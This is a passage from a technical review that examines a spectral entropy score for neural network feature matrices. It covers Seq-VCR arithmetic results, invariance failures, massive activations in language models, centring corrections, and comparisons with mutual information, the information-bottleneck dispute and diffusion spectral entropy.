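But good MIR and HDR values don't guarantee a good classifier. In a network in perfect neural collapse, reassigning the readout's weight vectors so that every class gets another class's vector makes every prediction wrong. Yet MIR and HDR keep their ideal values, because all pairs of classes are at the same angle and both Gram matrices therefore stay the same. Something similar happened in an experiment that averaged the weights of two trained networks. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing while MIR rose, which Song and colleagues found hard to explain. The ordinary classification loss rules out such cases during training, so the extra terms can help there even though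 they don't measure correctness. A simpler alternative would be to reward a small angle between each image's features and the weights of its class.

### A loss that raises entropy indirectly

*Seq-VCR* (Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent the middle-layer fall in entropy, which it treats as an obstacle to arithmetic. *Layer by Layer*, written by some of the same people, interprets the same kind of fall as useful compression.

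At each position in the text, the loss used by Arefin and colleagues compares the features of different training examples through their covariance matrix $C$. One term penalises every feature whose standard deviation is below 1, and the other penalises the squares of the covariances between different features. The loss doesn't contain the entropy, but if all features had equal variance and no covariance, the singular values of the centred table of these features would be equal and its entropy would be at the maximum. However, they report the entropy of a different table, which is not centred and has one row for each token of a single text.

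They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, an older model with 12 layers, to multiply two numbers. In some versions they inserted two pause tokens, which have no content but give the model extra computation before it answers.

| Training method | Four-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR | 52% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
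| Written-out intermediate steps | 100% | 100% |

Seq-VCR and pause tokens together have a very large effect. But Seq-VCR without pause tokens also raised the entropy in the middle layers, and accuracy on five-digit numbers stayed at 0%, so higher entropy alone was not enough in this model. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Seq-VCR raised accuracy from 0% to 97.4% and entropy by 10 to 20%. It also helped without pause tokens on two other tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers.

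The benefit did not extend to more general tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Seq-VCR with pause tokens raised accuracy from 19.1% to 20.2%. Writing out the steps gave 43.7%. With about 1,300 test questions, the 1.1-point gain could easily be chance. When Arefin and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on web text, Seq-VCR raised entropy by 3 to 5%, but the model predicted text about as well as it did without Seq-VCR.

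These experiments cannot separate the effect of entropy from the effects of the variance and covariance that the loss controls. The loss could help by keeping individual features active or by making training easier, with the higher entropy as a side effect. Its effect also depends on the layer. In GPT-2 Small with pause tokens, it worked at the first layer and the last two but not at the others, at least with the same settings. A more direct test would apply the variance and covariance terms separately and compare training runs that reach the same entropy by different means.

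Higher entropy is not a general goal either, since keeping it high delayed grokking in the experiments of Truong and colleagues.

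## What can mislead, and does the score measure information?

The score can change a lot while the network's function stays the same. In language models, a single token or a direction that all tokens share can determine most of the score. The score measures how evenly a table's squared size is divided among its patterns. This can be useful, but it is not mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Calling it information leads to the same problem as an earlier, much-debated claim about neural networks.

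### The same function with a different score

When the input to ReLU is three times as large, so is the output. We can therefore multiply a channel's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, and the network still computes the same function. Suppose the table after ReLU is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, and we do this to the first channel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

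The spectral weights change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, and the score falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With a factor $c$ instead of 3, the weights are $c^2/(1+c^2)$ and $1/(1+c^2)$, so the score approaches 0 as $c$ grows.

Adding a constant can have an equally large effect. Take a layer without ReLU and raise all its biases by $c$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1+c&-1+c\\-1+c&1+c\end{pmatrix}.$$

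The singular values are $2$ and $2c$. The score is 0 for $c=0$, 0.69 for $c=1$ and 0.06 for $c=10$. If the next layer multiplies the table by a weight matrix $W$, adding $c$ to every entry of the table adds the row $c\,(1,1)W$ to every row of the result. Subtracting that row from the next layer's bias restores the original output.

Between two linear steps, we can multiply the table by any invertible matrix $B$ and the next weights by $B^{-1}$ without changing the output. This works for the value vectors in an attention head, because the head only averages them and multiplies the result by another matrix. If the table has $r$ patterns, one choice of $B$ makes them all equally strong, which gives a score of $\ln r$, and another makes one pattern dominate, which gives a score near 0. A measure based on singular values that stayed the same under all such changes could therefore depend only on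 the rank.

In GPT-2 and Pythia, every layer that reads the residual stream first subtracts each token's average over the channels. Adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream can therefore change the score without affecting what the layers compute, even if the weights stay the same.

### Long vectors and shared directions in language models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the dip in the middle layers to one very long vector, that of the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such extreme values, called massive activations, appear abruptly within a single layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much of the hidden states' variance lies along the strongest direction, with and without the first token of each text:

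| Model | Maximum text length | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 128 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| GPT-2 | 512 | 95.56% | 3.94% |
| Pythia-160M | 128 | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 512 | 91.06% | 87.06% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 95.65% | 91.60% |

Variance is measured around the average, so these figures apply to centred tables. With 768 channels and a largest weight of 96.66%, GPT-2's score can be at most 0.37. Excluding the first token raises this limit to 6.55, close to the maximum of 6.64 for 768 channels.

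Leaving out the first token is not enough for Pythia. In the 160-million-parameter model, the largest weight is still 88.16%, which limits the score to 1.15. Excluding special tokens as well made no difference. Long vectors on punctuation could be one cause of the large weight.

The choice of tokens may also explain an apparent contradiction about Llama-3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reported values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but values that grew only gradually in Llama-3 8B, to 30 or 40 in the final layers. In models with large values in the middle layers, one or two patterns accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance there, while in models with gradual growth it took hundreds. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a very long first-token vector in almost every layer of Llama-3 8B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* studies the features of individual words, so its tables probably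 seldom included the first token.

A shared direction can dominate even if no vector is unusually long. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed an average vector for each vocabulary item and compared it with the average over all items. In GPT-2, the length of the overall average grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. The items' typical distance from it was about 0.8 times that length in the early and middle layers and 0.3 times at the last layer. If all items were equally far away, the overall average would account for 61% of the item vectors' total squared length in the early and middle layers and 92% at the last layer.

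*Lost in State Space* (2026) gives a more extreme example from Mamba's running state. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs over each of the same sentences gave vectors with an average cosine of 0.453. If all vectors have equal length, the score is about 0.001 for the final states and at most 1.77 for the averaged outputs.

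### Corrections and their costs

Each of the usual corrections fixes one of these problems and leaves others:

| Correction | Fixes | Can still mislead | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the first token | its long vector | long vectors on other tokens, shared directions | anything stored in that token |
| Subtract the column averages | offsets | long rows, rescaled channels | what all rows have in common |
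| Scale every row to length one | long rows | offsets | differences in length between tokens |
| Scale channels to equal variance | rescaled channels | other invertible changes | real differences in channel strength |
| Compare with a random table | effects of the table's shape | offsets, long rows, rescaled channels | nothing |

Work on language supports centring. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites Mu and Viswanath's 2018 finding that the mean and strongest components of word vectors reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning, and that removing them improved performance on other tasks. The paper also reports that the shared direction was about 60 times as pronounced in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next-highest of the six models it compared. Uncentred comparisons between models could therefore be especially misleading. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods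 Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a similarity measure that subtracts each neuron's average distinguished language families better than CKA, another common measure.

But centring can also hide rank collapse. Suppose 128 tokens have 64-coordinate vectors that are identical apart from tiny random differences. The uncentred score is close to 0, which correctly shows the collapse. Centring removes the common vector and leaves only the differences. Because the score ignores overall size, it would then be about 3.9, as for a random table, however small the differences are. A centred score is therefore easier to interpret if researchers also report what fraction of the squared size centring removed.

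The order of the corrections matters too. Suppose a table has 128 perpendicular rows, one of which is 1,000 times as long as the others. If we scale all rows to length one and then centre the table, the score is $\ln127\approx4.84$. If we centre first, we subtract part of the long row from every other row. That part is almost eight times as long as an ordinary row, so the ordinary rows end up pointing in nearly the same direction. Scaling them to length one doesn't undo this, and the score is about 0.16.

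A random baseline can match more than the matrix's shape. Shuffling each channel's values among the rows preserves the channel's average and spread but breaks its relation to the other channels. The gap between the real and shuffled scores would then reflect how the channels vary together. But shuffling also breaks up long rows, so a long row could still cause most of the gap.

### Is the score a mutual information?

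The mutual information between two random variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y),$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

To apply this to the rows and columns of a table, we need a probability for each entry. The natural choice is the squared entry of the normalised table, as for quantum amplitudes. Consider

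$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of the four entries has probability one quarter, so row and column are independent and their mutual information is 0. The score is still $\ln2$, because the rows are perpendicular and equally long.

In the quantum case, the score equals the mutual information of two observers' results if each observer chooses a measurement whose possible outcomes are the profiles in the singular value decomposition. Both observers then always find the same pattern number, which is $m$ with probability $p_m$. But a neural network doesn't draw patterns at random, so nothing in it corresponds to these results.

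The mutual information between a layer and its input is a different quantity again. If every input is equally likely and no two inputs produce the same features, the features identify the input completely. Two examples show that the score can be far lower or far higher than the mutual information:

| Inputs and features | Mutual information with the input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs, one channel with values 1, 2, 3, 4 | $\ln4\approx1.39$ | 0 |
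| 99 inputs with features (1, 0), one with (0, 9.95) | 0.06 | 0.69 |

In the first example, the table is separable because it has only one channel, yet that channel's value identifies the input. In the second, the features are nearly always the same, so they provide little information on average, but the one exceptional row has a large enough norm to make the two patterns equally strong.

If the features contain noise, the strengths of the patterns do affect the mutual information, though not as the score would suggest. For Gaussian features whose patterns have variances $\lambda_m$, with independent noise of variance $\nu$ in every channel, the information that the noisy features carry about the clean ones is

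$$I=\frac12\sum_m\ln\left(1+\frac{\lambda_m}{\nu}\right).$$

With $\nu=1$, two channels of variance 1 carry 0.69 nats of information. Tripling the amplitude of one channel raises its variance to 9 and the information to 1.50 nats, while the score falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The information rises because the stronger channel stands out more clearly from the noise, but the score falls because the other channel now has a smaller share of the total variance.

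### Which patterns carry the weight?

The spectral weights also don't measure what the patterns represent, so they can't show whether the readout uses them. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits and encoded the correct answer in the first ten pixels of every training image. In the test images, these pixels encoded random answers.

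When Nam and colleagues trained all the layers, the network came to rely on the ten pixels and generalised poorly. Ten patterns dominated its last hidden layer, and the network used only these, although they were irrelevant to recognising digits. When the researchers trained only the last layer, the patterns' strengths declined more gradually, and the network used the whole image and generalised better. The fully trained network should have the lower score, which would count as a good sign in many of the studies of hidden states. Nam and colleagues exposed the problem by comparing each pattern with the function that the network was supposed to learn. This comparison requires the patterns' profiles as well as their strengths.

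Weak patterns can also contain important information. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods* trained simple classifiers to recognise a text's language from a model's hidden states. It tested the components covering 98% of the variance separately from the rest, and concluded that language identity was still present but had moved out of the main components. The patterns that reveal the language could therefore have at most 2% of the weight in a centred table.

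### The debate over "classical entanglement"

Even if the score isn't a mutual information, it might still have a meaning in physics. Physicists have argued about a similar question since 1997, when Spreeuw described a classical analogy of entanglement. The polarisation of an ordinary light beam can vary across the beam, and we can describe this with a table that has a row for each spatial shape and a column for each polarisation. If one shape is polarised horizontally and another vertically, with equal strength, the table has the same singular values as a Bell state and a score of $\ln2$.

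Eberly and colleagues hold that entanglement is a property of vector spaces, with no distinction between classical and quantum entanglement as such. *Entanglement in Classical Optics* (2013) similarly treats entanglement as a consequence of mathematical structure alone, and says that the strange effects across distance require a further assumption about quantum measurement. On this view, a feature matrix could count as entangled, but the word would mean only that the matrix is not separable.

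Opponents of this usage think "entanglement" should imply more. In *Entanglement*, Paneru, Cohen and colleagues (2019) call "classical entanglement" a misnomer because classical physics fully explains these beams and a beam's two properties cannot be separated in space the way two particles can. *Existence, structure, and properties of quantum-like states* (2026) also treats the phenomenon as entirely classical.

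Korolkova, Sánchez-Soto and Leuchs (2024), in *An operational distinction between quantum entanglement and classical non-separability*, agree that there is a difference but don't think that distance or the number of particles explains it. They cite an experiment with a single ion whose position was entangled with its internal state. Researchers could measure both properties, and the two random results were correlated. With the classical beam, there is only one measurement. The experimenter sets a filter to select a spatial shape, and this setting determines the polarisation that the detector finds.

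Ghose (2026), in *Bell-like States in Classical Optics*, is more sympathetic to the classical analogy. He argues that fluctuating classical light can reproduce correlations that many physicists regard as a sign of quantum behaviour. But his setup depends on how the experimenter prepares the beams and which output events count. Ghose also distinguishes non-separability, an algebraic property, from its experimental uses.

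Both sides accept the mathematics, so this debate doesn't affect how the score is calculated, but it shows that little of the quantum meaning carries over to a feature matrix. Anyone can read the numbers stored in the matrix without getting a random result or disturbing the other entries. The matrix therefore lacks even the single measurement that the classical beam has, and it has no entangled pairs that two distant observers could concentrate by local operations.

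Chen and colleagues use the entropy only as a mathematical tool, and they also describe the method as independent of the basis. For a network, this independence is only partial. In quantum physics, a change of basis on one side must preserve lengths so that the probabilities still add up to one, and such a change never affects the entropy. A network also allows rescaling, which does affect the entropy.

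### A precedent: the information-bottleneck dispute

Another measure of information in neural networks had similar problems. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked each layer's mutual information with the network's input and with its output during training. Their network classified 4,096 inputs of 12 bits each and used tanh activations, which lie between −1 and 1. They estimated the information by sorting each neuron's values into 30 bins.

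They reported that training had two phases, in which the network first learned to fit the data and its layers then slowly lost information about the input. The second phase, compression, seemed to explain why networks generalise. It was consistent with the information-bottleneck theory, which holds that a good representation keeps what is relevant to the answer and discards the rest.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replaced tanh with ReLU, and the compression in the hidden layers disappeared. They explained the difference with a single neuron. As its weight grows, tanh pushes more and more values towards −1 or 1, until nearly all fall into the two outermost bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its values keep spreading out.

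Saxe and colleagues also found some networks that generalised without compressing and others that compressed without generalising. They described linear networks that compute the same function but differ in measured information, similar to the rescaled ReLU network, which has a different score but computes the same function as the original.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) concluded that the earlier studies had tracked clustering. Without bins, the input to a tanh network can almost always be identified from its features, so the mutual information stays at $\ln4096\approx8.3$ nats throughout training, or is infinite if the inputs are continuous. The observed changes therefore came from binning, which changes the estimate when the features of different inputs move close together. With narrower bins, the curves approached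 the constant 8.3.

They then made the information meaningful by adding a little random noise to every hidden neuron. In a test on handwritten digits, a small amount of noise left the average number of errors at 50. In these noisy networks, the information sometimes fell during training and always followed the degree of clustering. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, this noise is part of the network's operation, unlike the earlier bins, which were only part of the measurement.

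The original claim was not entirely an artefact. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information incorrectly, and they presented a ReLU network with both phases. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) trained networks whose neurons could take at most 256 different values, so they could calculate the information exactly. They found compression in the output layer in every experiment. The last hidden layer also showed compression with tanh but not with ReLU, and no other hidden layer showed it.

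The score needs no bins, but it requires other choices, such as whether to centre the table and, for weight matrices, how to reshape it. Claims about compression in the middle layers of language models also resemble the earlier claim, and Skean and colleagues explain the dip with information-bottleneck theory. A low score there does not mean the model has lost information about the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states at each depth, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where the entropy is low. They attribute this to compression, but since one long vector causes most of the dip, the other tokens may remain as distinct as before.

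### What can defenders reply?

Defenders of the score can reply that a pattern's strength matters even when rescaling leaves the function unchanged. A linear readout learns strong patterns more easily than weak ones, and Nam and colleagues note that the readout generalises better when the strongest patterns match the target. Two networks with the same function but different scores can therefore behave differently in further training. This is a good reason to measure pattern strength, although it concerns learning rather than information.

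The spectrum can also help predict attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention in later layers. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) centred the hidden states across tokens and computed five summaries of their singular values, including the entropy and the effective rank. Adding these to a predictor based on current attention raised its average precision from 0.857 to 0.913, with a 95% interval of 0.028 to 0.087 for the gain. The hidden states evidently contain a useful signal, but the result doesn't show how much of it comes from the entropy.

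The most developed alternative is diffusion spectral entropy, which Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*. It treats each row of the feature matrix as a point and imagines a walker who moves at random between the points, with nearby points more likely to come next. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of these probabilities and the walker takes $t$ steps, the entropy is

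$$S_D=-\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{|\lambda_i|^t}{\sum_j|\lambda_j|^t}.$$

More steps suppress the small eigenvalues, which reduces the effect of noise. Adding the same row to every point leaves the distances unchanged, so offsets have no effect, but rescaling a channel still has an effect.

Liao and colleagues also define a corresponding mutual information between the features $Z$ and the class labels $Y$. As *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) writes it, it is the entropy of all the points minus the average entropy within each class:

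$$I_D(Z;Y)=S_D(Z)-\sum_y p(y)\,S_D(Z\mid Y=y).$$

They tested both quantities on six image classifiers and three data sets. The entropy generally rose during training. The information about the input rose for handwritten digits but mostly fell for two sets of photographs, so these results do not support a general compression phase. The information about the labels rose when networks learned a real task. When networks memorised nonsense labels, that information soon fell to about zero, according to slides by Liu (2023).

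That last result is useful, but it also shows that $I_D$ isn't Shannon's mutual information. If every image in a fixed set has distinct features, the features determine the image and therefore its label. With ten equally common labels, the true mutual information is then $\ln10\approx2.30$, even if the labels are nonsense. $I_D$ detects clustering, like the bins in the earlier dispute, so it is near zero for nonsense labels because images with the same label don't lie close together.

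Users may want to know how well features cluster by class. Across 962 pretrained image models, Liao and colleagues found that $I_D$ between features and labels correlated with accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, though computing this quantity requires labels. Liu's slides also report that networks that started with low diffusion entropy trained faster and ended up performing better. Both results concern diffusion entropy, so they don't show that the score of a feature matrix would predict performance equally well.
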